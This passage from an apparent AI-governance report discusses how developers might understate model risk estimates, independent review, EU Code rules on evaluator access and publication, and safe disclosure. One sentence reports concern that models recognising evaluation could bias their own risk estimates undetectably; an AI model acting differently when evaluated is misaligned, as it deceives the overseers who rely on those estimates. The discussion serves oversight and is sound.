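A developer that estimates its own model's risk has a reason to want a low estimate. Setting the limit on acceptable risk in advance prevents the developer from deciding afterwards that a high risk is acceptable. But Koessler and colleagues point out that a firm limit also increases the incentive to produce a low estimate.

A developer could understate the expected toll without making any single number look absurd. Lowering each of the six inputs by 20% (the invented group's number of attempts, its chance of success at each of the four steps, and the harm) would cut the toll from 12 deaths a year to about 3. A reviewer who looked at each input separately might accept all six, so the reviewer should also check whether the doubtful choices mostly push the total in the same direction.

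Koessler and colleagues suggest using more outside assessors and giving each step to a different one, so that nobody can easily steer the overall estimate. But the assessors may picture different attackers, and none of them would be responsible for the links between steps. It may be better for several outsiders to each estimate the whole chain independently.

At the workshop, some participants wanted developers to build the basic risk models and outsiders to challenge or extend them with their own information. They warned that an organisation should not help a developer with a risk model and later audit that model. If developers choose and pay their own reviewers, those who want more work may be reluctant to object. Jackson and colleagues also list randomly assigning evaluators as a possible safeguard.

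When AI models simulate experts, a developer might use its own model to estimate the danger from that same model or a closely related one. Jackson and colleagues worry that as models get better at recognising when they are being evaluated, their estimates could become biased in ways that are hard to detect.

The EU Code requires developers to give independent evaluators access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. It also bars developers from retaliating against evaluators who follow the rules and publish their findings. Within the company, developers must assign four kinds of responsibility. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists these as oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Assigning them makes it clearer who should object to a bad estimate, but everyone in those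 roles may still depend on the company for a salary, so outside review remains necessary.

### Publishing an assessment without helping attackers

A full biological scenario could show an attacker which route is most likely to work and where previous groups failed. But if the developer removes everything useful to an attacker, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the estimate is sound.

Jackson and colleagues recommend sharing general findings with the public, and detailed scenarios and estimates only with trusted technical bodies. Participants suggested that the structure of a risk model is often more useful to share than its exact numbers, which may be more sensitive and harder to apply elsewhere. That seems right for many cyberattacks, whose main steps are already in public catalogues. In biology, the structure may be more dangerous to share than the numbers, because an unfamiliar route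 could help an attacker even without probabilities.

For the invented group, a public version could describe the attackers' skill and resources, name the steps by function, and give the range of expected deaths with the date of the assessment. It could also state which outside reviewers had seen the full version, how many estimates they disputed and how far their own totals differed. Readers couldn't check the virology themselves, but they would learn whether independent reviewers had checked it and whether they agreed.

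The EU Code partly separates public and official access. Developers must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework within five business days of confirming it, and the law protects confidential information they submit. They generally can't delay an outside evaluator's publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, unless the case is exceptional, for instance because publishing would materially increase the risk. A developer could misuse that exception to hide an embarrassing result, so someone independent should judge whether the longer delay is justified.

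Developers may also not disclose a danger they haven't yet fixed, for fear of being sued or losing customers. Workshop participants suggested legal protection for companies that report these dangers in good faith. They pointed to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as a model because it gave companies a trusted third party to report to when they hesitated to share data directly with regulators. A similar body for AI could collect reports of near misses and failed safeguards from several developers and share the lessons without identifying the company or publishing the attack. It could also tell assessors when an assumption in their models no longer holds.
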